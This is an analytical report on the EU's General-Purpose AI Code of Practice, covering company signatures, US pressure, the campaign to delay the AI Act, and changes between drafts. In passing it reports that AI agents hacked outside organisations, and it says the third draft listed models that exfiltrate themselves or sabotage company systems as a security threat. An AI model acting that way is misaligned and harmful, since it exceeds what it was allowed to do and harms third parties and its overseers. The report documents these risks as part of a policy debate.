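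Elon Musk's company xAI announced a day later that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". The AI Act does not clearly provide for this choice. Article 56 lets companies whose models carry no systemic risk commit only to the duties that apply to all providers, which is the reverse of what xAI did. The Commission accepted the signature anyway and said xAI would have to show by other means that it complied with the transparency and copyright duties.

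In mid-July, Bertuzzi had described such partial signatures as the Commission's last resort. They would help it avoid embarrassment if few companies signed, but a chapter would be worthless if every major provider opted out of it. Copyright was clearly the chapter most at risk. In the end, xAI was the only major company to sign only part of the code, and Google accepted the Copyright chapter while complaining about it.

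Meta could also have signed a single chapter. By the time it announced its refusal, several competitors had promised to sign the whole Code, so the refusal could no longer make the Code fail. Threatening not to sign gave companies the most leverage while the drafters were still writing.

### Meta since enforcement began

Meta had still not signed a year later. When the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) called Meta the "notable exception" among leading Western AI labs. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. That was fewer than the 26 of August 2025, but the list still included all the large companies named above. Meta was not listed, and neither was Apple, which had been on the reported list for the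 provider workshops.

The Commission can now demand information, have models evaluated, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines and take a model off the market. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. But the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes these talks as the office's "first tool of choice", with the formal powers kept for cases where talking is not enough.

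The first companies to come under public scrutiny were signatories of the code. In October 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month.

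None of this reporting mentions a comparable step against Meta under the AI Act. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes an order the Commission issued against Meta in 2026, but it concerned rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, not the Code.

The "target" that Bertuzzi described has not led to any visible action so far, but it is early. Models that Meta released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office may be questioning the company in undisclosed talks. The AI Office is also short of staff and has started with companies whose agents caused incidents, whether or not those companies had signed. The Commission also has to weigh the political risk of acting against a large American company.

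The most certain disadvantage to Meta of not signing is modest. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently. Meta's competitors can use it to discuss what the measures mean in practice, and their conclusions may well influence what the Commission later accepts from a company that did not sign.

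## The US administration's objections

When Joel Kaplan rejected the second draft in February 2025, he also said that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that "we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience", according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's Bloomberg story, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the European Commission a letter opposing the Code. The letter repeated much of what Meta and other companies had been saying for months, though no public evidence shows that Meta asked for it.

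The US and the EU were already in dispute over how the EU regulates American companies. In January, President Trump called the EU's technology rules "a form of taxation". At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance asked for a regulatory regime that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it" (quoted in Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). The US Trade Representative's report on foreign trade barriers that year criticised the AI Act, according to NetChoice (2025), a trade association that welcomed the criticism. In the week news of the letter broke, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million in competition cases, and a spokesman for the US National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". The Commission, which oversaw the Code, also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so it had to discuss tariffs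 with the same administration.

### The April letter

Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) were the first to report on the letter, on 25 April, in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. They wrote that it had gone to the Commission and several European governments, and that it opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Bloomberg reported the same a day later, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither outlet named the governments or listed the thirteen drafters among the recipients.

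The date of the letter is uncertain. Haeck put it in late April, which would be several weeks after written comments on the third draft closed. Bloomberg wrote only that the Mission had contacted the Commission "in the last few weeks".

Only a few phrases of the letter are public. Politico, Haeck's employer, obtained it and reported that the administration said the draft had "flaws" and that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". The administration also asked for improvements "to better enable AI innovation". Haeck noted that it was borrowing the Commission's new emphasis on innovation. The complaint about elements missing from the Act is weak for the same reason as Meta's later one, because a code is meant to add detail.

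*How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gives a fuller account of the requests, based on a "detailed commentary" that MLex had seen. Bertuzzi called the American move a démarche, a formal representation by one government to another. According to his summary, the US government wanted the Code to be more flexible, less prescriptive and closer to the AI Act, with stronger protection for trade secrets and a clearer explanation of how the Code related to EU copyright law.

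In the démarche, the US administration asked the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act or "at least" to deal with the flaws in the Code. *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, another version of the same Bloomberg story, cites one unnamed person for a slightly different request, that the EU put the whole Act on hold unless it addressed the American concerns. Two outlets reported the request for a pause, one of them after seeing a document, so it is fairly well established. In both versions, changing the Code was the less drastic way to satisfy Washington. The drafters could act only on that part of the request, because they had no say over when the law applied.

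Only Bloomberg's unnamed source said that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and that the US government offered EU officials access to its technology experts for further clarifications. No report says whether the Commission accepted the offer or whether any of the experts spoke to a drafter.

Some details of the objections changed as other outlets repeated them. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* put "excessively burdensome" in quotation marks, although Bloomberg had only paraphrased its source. It also wrote that the US Mission had insisted on the Code's withdrawal, whereas Bloomberg and MLex had described opposition to the Code in its current form. A demand for withdrawal would have left the drafters nothing to revise. Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity because the letter was not public, and no full text appears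 to have come out since.

Haeck and the Bloomberg reporters do not mention a tariff threat in the letter. The US Mission had little need to include one because a trade dispute was under way.

### The Commission's response

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the letter had arrived, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission would not back down on implementing the Code. The Commission did not publish a reply to the individual objections.

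The Commission did not withdraw the Code, and it published the final text on 10 July, during the tariff talks with Washington. Regnier had ruled out a pause a few days earlier. The Commission therefore did not grant the two largest requests reported from the letter, at least that summer. It could still have made concessions in the wording, which would have been much harder to see.

PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (2025) reported in May that the Commission was also open to "limited" changes to the AI Act itself. A year later, EU governments and members of the European Parliament agreed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in law enforcement, until 2 December 2027. This gave Washington part of the pause it had requested, but did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models that the Code covers. The news report republished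 by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links the wider simplification drive to complaints from businesses about overlapping rules, so the delay cannot be attributed to American pressure alone.

The Commission also faced opposing pressure from members of the European Parliament, and would have risked a fight with them if it had given Washington everything it wanted. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Haeck that the Code must not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy". In May, according to PYMNTS, he said that lawmakers were considering taking the Commission to court if the Code contradicted the law.

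### American companies and their government

On 8 May, about two weeks after the first reports of the letter, an AI Office official told Kroet that American companies were "very proactive" and that there was no sense they were "pulling back because of a change in the administration". At the end of June, however, Nemitz and Oueslati argued that US companies had "used non-signing to signal their support for the US government".

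These statements can be reconciled because the official was talking about participation in the drafting, while Nemitz and Oueslati were talking about signatures. When asked, the official could not say whether the companies were likely to sign. A company can attend every workshop and comment on every draft but still refuse to sign, and a company that wants a weaker text has good reason to keep attending.

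The evidence for the critics' claim is thin, however. Their only example was Meta's announcement in February, and Kaplan's remarks at the time suggest nearly the opposite relationship, since he expected the administration to support Meta. The idea that refusing to sign was a way of showing loyalty also fits badly with what happened a month later, when most of the large American providers, including Meta's main competitors, agreed to sign despite Washington's objections. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google had accompanied Trump on his trip to the Gulf in May, so their companies do not appear to have fallen out with the White House.

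A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. The administration's hostility to European rules may have made a threat not to sign the code more credible, because a company that refused could expect political support at home. That would have strengthened the companies' bargaining position even if none of them meant to send Washington a message.

### How the pressure could have reached the drafters

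The letter could have influenced the Code without any drafter reading it. The most direct route was through the Commission's AI Office, whose officials could have passed on the American objections openly or simply told the drafters which measures were likely to cause trouble. This is consistent with MLex's account of the delay, in which the Commission needed time to win over companies while Washington applied pressure. But no public record shows what officials told the drafters about the letter, and the drafters' confidentiality declarations prevent them from saying.

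Going through national governments was less promising, because a government that agreed with Washington would still have had to persuade the AI Office or the drafters. The recipients' names are not public, so it is impossible to check whether any of them later repeated the American points.

The route through companies is much better documented and was used long before the letter. In the confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of providers thanked the chairs and vice-chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications in the second. The drafters had made those clarifications by December 2024, before Trump took office. American business groups were also making the letter's main arguments by then. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said the first draft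 went beyond the AI Act, would disproportionately burden US companies and raised serious intellectual property concerns.

By April 2025, the drafters had probably already heard nearly every point known to be in the letter. The US Mission added a government's backing to those points. That backing mattered more to the Commission, which had tariffs to negotiate, than to the drafters, who were thirteen academics and researchers.

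In May, Yoshua Bengio, one of the drafters, said publicly that they should treat the letter as helpful suggestions for improving the Code rather than as an attempt to find fault with it (Hersey, 2025, *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*). He also called the drafting process "exemplary". His comments show that at least one of the chairs was willing to consider the American points on their merits. They may also have been diplomatic, since publicly dismissing the letter while the text was unfinished would have made the Commission's position more difficult.

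### The letter and the final text

Some later changes to the text went in the direction Washington wanted. They are poor evidence that the letter had an effect, because its known requests are so general that almost any cut or exception could count as "more flexibility", and almost any deletion as closer alignment with the AI Act. The commentary MLex saw may have named individual measures that could be compared with the final text, but it is not public.

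Companies were making the same requests at about the same time. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of the draft "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". If the drafters removed a measure criticised both in this paper and by the US Mission, outsiders could not tell which objection had persuaded them, or whether they had decided on the change themselves. A change that only Washington had requested would be much stronger evidence of US influence, but no known request concerning the Code came from Washington alone.

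The final text did not satisfy all the requests. It still asks for independent evaluators, which the AI Act does not expressly require. When Google agreed to sign, it still complained about copyright and trade secrets, two of the five subjects in Bertuzzi's summary of the démarche. Google had its own reasons to complain, but its statement would be hard to explain if the drafters had fully met the American requests on these points.

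PYMNTS claimed more broadly in May that American pressure was partly responsible for earlier changes that had made the Code friendlier to industry. The April letter cannot have caused changes in a draft published on 11 March, but the general political climate might have. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that it had, and in March they were concerned that the Commission might be trying to curry favour with the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). This was a suspicion about motives, and the companies' own lobbying explains the changes equally well.

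### Later American statements

The administration made its clearest later statement on the Code on 30 July 2025, when most of the large American providers were about to sign. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the companies were being forced to sign to reach the EU's large market, and called this "unfortunate" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). A former EU policymaker strongly disputed his assessment.

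If Kratsios meant that companies were legally obliged to sign, he was wrong, as Meta's refusal twelve days earlier had shown. His claim was more plausible if he meant practical pressure, because the Commission had promised benefits to signatories. His own policy also gave American companies a reason to sign. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) records him saying at an event the same day that "everyone in the world should be using our technology", which American providers could hardly achieve while staying out of the EU.

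After the summer, American criticism was mostly about European regulation in general. The July trade deal between the US and the EU did not end the argument. According to Chatham House, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". In March 2026, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, asked for "an easing of AI and biotech hurdles" in a speech to American businesses in Europe (Puzder, 2026, *Remarks by Andrew Puzder*). He said the EU needed "far fewer regulations, not just simpler ones", but did not mention the Code.

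In September 2026, the administration used a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina to urge other countries not to follow Europe's approach to AI. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the contrast was not "so like black and white", because state laws and court cases were creating similar safeguards in the United States, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). By then Washington also had a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, under which companies may give officials access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model, saying the process was voluntary "but we of course did it".

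## The campaign to delay the AI Act

The US administration asked the European Commission in April 2025 to pause the AI Act. By early July, several EU governments, a group of start-ups and the heads of some of Europe's largest companies had asked for a delay too. The thirteen drafters had no say over the law's dates, but their Code was two months late, and the campaigners cited its absence as one of their main arguments.

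### How the EU stops a clock

The EU "stops the clock" on a law by passing a short second law that postpones the date its duties apply without changing the duties themselves. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Hints at Delaying the AI Act* (2025) gives two recent precedents. In 2024 the EU postponed its rules on deforestation by a year. In 2025 it postponed parts of two sustainability laws, one on what companies must report and one on the checks they must carry out. The sustainability delay took less than seven weeks from proposal to publication, which is very fast for the EU.

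Only the Commission can propose such a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, must both approve it. That made timing important, because the campaign concerned duties that were to start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models, which the Code covers, were to apply from 2 August 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that analyses CVs or assesses loan requests, were to follow a year later.

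In mid-June, Inside Global Tech calculated that Parliament and the Council would have to agree before 10 July to postpone the general-purpose duties before they began, because Parliament's last session before the summer was that week. The Commission had not yet proposed a delay. It had more than a year to postpone the high-risk duties, but postponing the general-purpose duties in time was already close to impossible.

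### The ministers' meeting

Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, put the idea before telecommunications ministers on 6 June. In *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025), MLex described this as a Polish proposal to delay the Act where technical standards were missing. The Polish note, published as the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), is more cautious. It is a ten-page summary of stakeholders' suggestions, "offered for further analysis". One row of a table suggests reusing the sustainability mechanism for technology laws, such as the AI Act, whose compliance tools are not available. The note does not mention the Code. It lists the thirteen organisations that attended a Polish roundtable on simplification in April, all of them industry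 associations or alliances.

Poland went further at the meeting when its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism in public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Jan Kavalírek, a Czech deputy minister, wanted two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late, and Denmark wanted a general moratorium on new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Spain's minister, Óscar López, objected, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

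Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, the EU should "not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". She also complained that the discussion had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Her remark was likely to make this worse, because a company that thought the law might be postponed had less reason to commit to a code for complying with it.

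Virkkunen did not specify which parts she meant. In *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), MLex reported on 11 June that discussions inside the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk duties. In the same article, Standerski opposed an unconditional pause, partly because companies might then slow their work on the standards. But he thought the EU should be able to pause the general-purpose rules if the Code was not ready in time.

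Standerski admitted that the dates did not fit, because the Commission planned to propose its amendments only in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the law. This would have done little for providers of general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself.

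Industry groups set fewer conditions. On 5 June the technology lobby group CCIA Europe told the Commission that, with the Code still missing, the August deadline left companies too little time. Three weeks later it called on European leaders to halt the law "until all the missing elements are in place", according to Stieffatre's *AI Act*. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed a delay. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber on the day of the ministers' meeting, objected to the law's "overly broad" language and unclear obligations. A finished Code might have clarified some of the obligations but could not have narrowed the law.

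### The start-ups' letter and the executives' letter

In late June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze on the rules. This inspired Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, to draft an open letter, which Sifted made public on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Caroli and Uuk counted 33 founders and investors among the signatories, including people from the AI companies Lovable and Synthesia. The signatories called the Code "incomplete" and argued that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form".

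Some of their arguments had little to do with the Code. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted that start-ups might lack the resources to comply, while bigger companies could afford lawyers. This worry is reasonable for the high-risk rules, which can apply to a small company selling recruitment software, but much less convincing for the Code's most demanding chapter, which concerned only about eleven companies. Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, Alexandru Voica, warned that each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. That problem also applies mainly to high-risk systems, since the Commission alone enforces the general-purpose duties.

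The executives' letter followed on 3 July, organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties. They pointed out that the Code for the general-purpose duties "has yet to be released".

Accounts differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) gave 44 companies, citing the Financial Times, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gave 46 signatories, including associations. The letter on the initiative's website has 58 names, six of them from associations or the initiative itself. Some people probably signed after publication.

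Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies all signed the letter. Most of these companies use AI but do not sell general-purpose models. Mistral was the obvious exception, but it soon agreed to sign the Code. Caroli and Uuk found its signature on the letter hard to understand, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said publicly three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

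The missing Code justified a delay of a few months at most, to give companies time to read the text once it came out, and the drafters presented that text to participants on the day the letter appeared. The executives' other reason better explains why they sought two years. They wanted time for "further simplification of the new rules", and hoped the Commission would use the delay to change the general-purpose duties as well as the high-risk ones.

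### The Commission's refusal

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected a pause the next day. He told reporters that the deadlines were in a law that Parliament and the Council had adopted, and that the Commission had to enforce it. The Reuters article *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) described this as a dismissal of pressure from companies and several EU countries.

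Regnier was right that the Commission could not suspend the law by itself, but it could propose an amendment, as it had for the sustainability laws a few months earlier. He also mentioned that companies might instead get a later date for signatories to start applying the Code, a service desk to help with compliance, and an "omnibus" later in the year that would amend several digital laws at once to simplify them. The refusal protected the August 2025 date but left the Commission free to propose delaying the high-risk rules.

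Reporters noticed a conflict with Virkkunen's statement to Politico earlier that week that the Commission would soon decide whether to stop the clock. According to the European Commission's transcript, one journalist understood that the decision would depend on the technical standards. Heise online reported that Virkkunen would decide by the end of August and would consider a delay only if the Code was not ready. Regnier was asked twice whether the decision was still coming, and he did not withdraw Virkkunen's statement. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described the refusal of a general grace period as the Commission's position "at this stage".

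### The case against delay

On 25 June, before either business letter, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their main concern was the content of the Code. ALLAI, which co-signed the letter, describes it in *Open Letter* as a call to resist those attacking the Code at the last minute.

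The signatories warned that the major model providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They asked for mandatory third-party testing and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They also argued that weaker rules for model providers would shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and smaller firms. This was a good answer to the start-ups, because a small company that builds on someone else's model cannot easily test or document it and depends on the provider to do both properly.

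In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts asked the Commission to enforce the law on time. They found it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry were citing late standards to justify a delay, because they considered industry mainly responsible for the lateness. This claim relies on earlier criticism by campaign groups and concerns the standards for high-risk systems, so it does not establish that companies made the Code late. These groups also thought industry had influenced the drafting of the Code too heavily, so they were defending the law's timetable more than the drafters' work.

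Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk made the most detailed argument that the rules were ready, on the morning the Code came out. Caroli had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, and Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had taken part in drafting the Code. They pointed out that companies had known the August date for a year and could comply without the Code. Many of the companies facing the strictest rules had also published their own safety frameworks. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices.

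This is convincing for the largest providers, which had followed every draft, but less so for smaller firms, which still could not be sure whether the rules covered them.

Some politicians took a middle position. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told an IAPP event that a delay was acceptable, but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

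### What the EU postponed in 2026

Publication of the Code on 10 July removed the campaigners' best argument about general-purpose models, and they then campaigned mainly about high-risk systems. Poland now asked only for a six- to twelve-month suspension of penalties for those systems, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency, and the Czech Republic still supported a pause. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes the digital rights group CDT, which saw a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause could lead governments to put off appointing the authorities meant to enforce the law.

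On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027, as Euronews (2025) reported. It wanted to make the delay conditional, much as Standerski had suggested in June. Parliament and the Council rejected the condition and set fixed dates, according to Mondaq. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

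| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The executives had asked for a two-year delay, but they got sixteen months for one group of high-risk systems and twelve for the other. The official reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities had not been set up on time. If CDT was right, the debate about a pause contributed to one of these problems.

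Neither reason applied to general-purpose models. Their providers had had a Code since July 2025, and the Commission supervised them. The amendment also expanded the AI Office's role, giving it sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the model and the system come from the same corporate group. Previously, both had to come from the same company. The closest these companies came to relief was a few extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market.

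### Pressure to finish or pressure to soften

The campaign gave the drafters a strong reason to finish. Standerski had tied a pause in the general-purpose rules to the Code being late, and, according to heise online, so had Virkkunen. Once the Code was out, neither had grounds for a pause. Another missed date in July would have badly hurt anyone in the Commission who wanted to keep the August deadline.

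The campaign may not have made the drafters work faster. On 12 May, more than three weeks before the ministers met, the head of the AI Office had already promised the Code for July. The calls to delay the Act probably made it harder to defend postponing the Code again, but they did not bring its date forward.

The evidence that the campaign softened the text is weaker. The executives named no measure in the Code that they wanted changed, and their letter came too late to affect more than the last few days of work. Caroli and Uuk wrote that the drafters and the AI Office had worked "relentlessly" for two months to accommodate industry's concerns. Five members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But the model providers had been threatening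 since February not to sign, which explains such concessions at least as well as the calls for a delay do.

The campaign for delay and the drafters' shortage of time may have worked together. Companies that wanted the law postponed could only gain from further disagreement over the Code, and the drafters could have been tempted to drop a disputed measure instead of defending it for another month. No public evidence shows whether they did so for this reason.

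## What changed in the third draft, March 2025

The drafters published their third draft on 11 March 2025. The US Mission's letter, the missed deadline and the calls to delay the law all came later, so none of them can explain what changed in it. Meta and Google had publicly attacked the second draft in early February, but comments on that draft had closed on 15 January, so the drafters probably already had most of the companies' objections in writing.

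In the safety part of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters added short notes on what they had changed since December and, usually, why. A comparison with their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) largely confirms these notes, though they make some changes sound more technical than they were.

### From 21 commitments to 18

The third draft kept the second draft's two commitments for all providers, on documentation and copyright, and reduced the commitments for providers of models with systemic risk from nineteen to sixteen. The European Commission called this "a more streamlined structure".

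The number of commitments fell mostly because the drafters rearranged them. They moved the list of systemic risks, which had counted as a commitment, to an appendix. They merged evidence collection with risk analysis. They also combined the decisions on whether a risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead with the model, which a company would normally make together.

The main cuts were to what the commitments required. Under the second draft, companies had to reassess the risks of a released model at least every six months. They also had to review their safety framework, the document setting out how they manage risk, at least that often, and check six months after each release whether they had followed it. The third draft required a new risk assessment only when a company had reason to believe that circumstances had materially changed. It made the framework review annual, or earlier after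 such a change, and dropped the separate check on whether the company had followed the framework, though companies still had to cover that question when they updated a model's report.

The drafters openly attributed this change to feedback, "in particular" from providers, that the reviews would create paperwork without a matching gain in safety. Industry had opposed six-monthly reports. The change is defensible, because a model's risks don't change on a fixed schedule. But the third draft left each company to decide for itself whether anything important had changed, while a fixed date leaves it no discretion.

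The cybersecurity rules changed in a similar way. Both the second and third drafts required companies to protect unreleased models to a level defined by the American think tank RAND, high enough to stop well-resourced criminals but not necessarily states. But after complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the drafters turned the required steps, such as background checks on staff, into examples. They also listed a new threat, a model that copies itself out of the company's systems or sabotages them.

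### The end of the key performance indicators

The second draft had three levels, from commitments to measures to key performance indicators (KPIs), which were the most specific. Each KPI was a figure or check that a company could use to show it was carrying out a measure.

One example is how hard a company tries to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. Testers who make little effort may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it can. The second draft therefore set targets for the engineering hours spent on this work, based on the hours spent on the company's largest internal project unrelated to safety. The target was 75% of that project's hours for the highest levels of risk and 33% for lower ones.

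The drafters removed all the KPIs in March and told participants not to expect them in the final text. They wrote that counting engineering hours seemed wrong for the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient. They objected to many other KPIs because of "specification gaming", which means hitting a target without achieving its purpose.

This reason is convincing for some of the figures. One KPI set a target of two kinds of evidence, on average, gathered without testing the model. A company could have met it with a quick literature review and a quick look at competitors' products. Another KPI was that a company's review of its own framework should "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded lenient reviewers. The reason is less convincing for the target that half of the evaluations for the gravest risks should be reproduced. A company could have chosen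 easy evaluations to reproduce, but the results would still have been more reliable than unrepeated ones.

The drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments in place of the KPIs. Companies had to explain how they had drawn out the model's abilities in each evaluation. For each risk, they also had to describe their testers' qualifications, access and resources. A few numbers remained in the measures as guidance. For example, giving evaluators at least 20 business days could indicate that they had had enough time. Companies could satisfy some measures on internal risk management by following existing international standards.

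The AI Office would therefore have received more explanation but fewer figures it could compare between companies. The office was short of staff, and would have found it harder to read a dozen long justifications than to compare a dozen percentages. The drafters also dropped an aim that companies should, where possible, define levels of risk on a common scale, because it conflicted with the freedom to define those levels in different ways.

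Industry had asked for the KPIs to be removed, but the drafters had never firmly committed to these particular ones. In December they had called the KPIs preliminary and labelled those in the safety part "potential". In March they added that some companies had misread the KPIs on internal responsibility as compulsory.

### The list of compulsory risks

The second draft named five risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess:

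- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale, harmful manipulation
- large-scale, illegal discrimination
- loss of human oversight

In March, the drafters kept four of these on the compulsory list and renamed the last one "loss of control". They moved discrimination to a separate list of risks for companies to consider.

Critics were right that the third draft made discrimination an optional risk. They said the same of other fundamental-rights risks, but most of those were already optional in the second draft, from December. Its list of additional risks included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Manipulation, which the second draft linked to election interference, stayed compulsory.

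Under the third draft, a company still had to assess a risk outside the compulsory list if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, so calling these risks "optional" is slightly too simple. The company also had to describe to the AI Office how it had looked for them. On paper this was firmer than the second draft, which in one passage committed companies to considering the additional risks and in another only invited them to. But each company judged for itself which risks it could foresee, so a company that didn't foresee its model causing discrimination could leave that risk out.

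The March draft also required less of a company that did assess discrimination. The December draft would have required it to define levels for every risk it identified, including a level it considered unacceptable. In March, the drafters required levels only for the compulsory risks, citing feedback that levels might not suit other risks. The company still had to explain how it would decide whether those other risks were acceptable.

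In their note on the selection of risks, the drafters gave only a general reason, that they had tried to offer guidance while keeping the process "practical and feasible". They did not mention discrimination. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. The AI Office had also questioned the list. In a box in the second draft, it wrote that systemic risk had to mean the same for all providers, including those that did not sign the code, so parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines.

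The change angered lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act. In late March, the Financial Times reported that they had written to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. The signatories included Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states. They argued that the most powerful providers had to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that narrowing an agreed law through a code of practice was dangerous and undemocratic.

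The lawmakers had a good legal argument, because the AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too, so the drafters could reasonably doubt that discrimination met this condition. Yet they had thought in December that it did, and the definition had not changed since. The lawmakers were therefore entitled to a fuller explanation than the note provides.

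The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI's effects on society, also criticised the narrower range of risks. It found the safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", published in November.

### Outside evaluation

The companies did much worse on outside evaluation, where the drafters made the rules stricter. In December, a company needed outside assessors before release only for risks where it lacked the necessary expertise or information, or where it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market.

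Under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the model was derived from a safe model or at least as safe as one already on the market. To qualify for the exemption, the new model could not score higher on the relevant benchmarks, have additional capabilities, or pose any new risk of harm that the company could foresee. Companies usually release a flagship model because it is better than the last one, so few flagships would have qualified.

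The third draft also required more of companies that could not find an outside assessor. Under the December draft, a company that had searched in good faith could rely on its own tests and explain why. Under the March draft, it also had to count the missing assessment as a source of risk when deciding whether the model was acceptable. After release, the company had to give outside researchers free access to the model for non-commercial safety research, including access to versions without some of the usual safeguards.

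The third draft included some concessions. The duty to use assessors before release would have started only on 2 November 2025, three months after the law's duties began to apply. Companies could also have compared a new model with one released before 2 May 2025, even if the older model had never gone through the Code's procedures.

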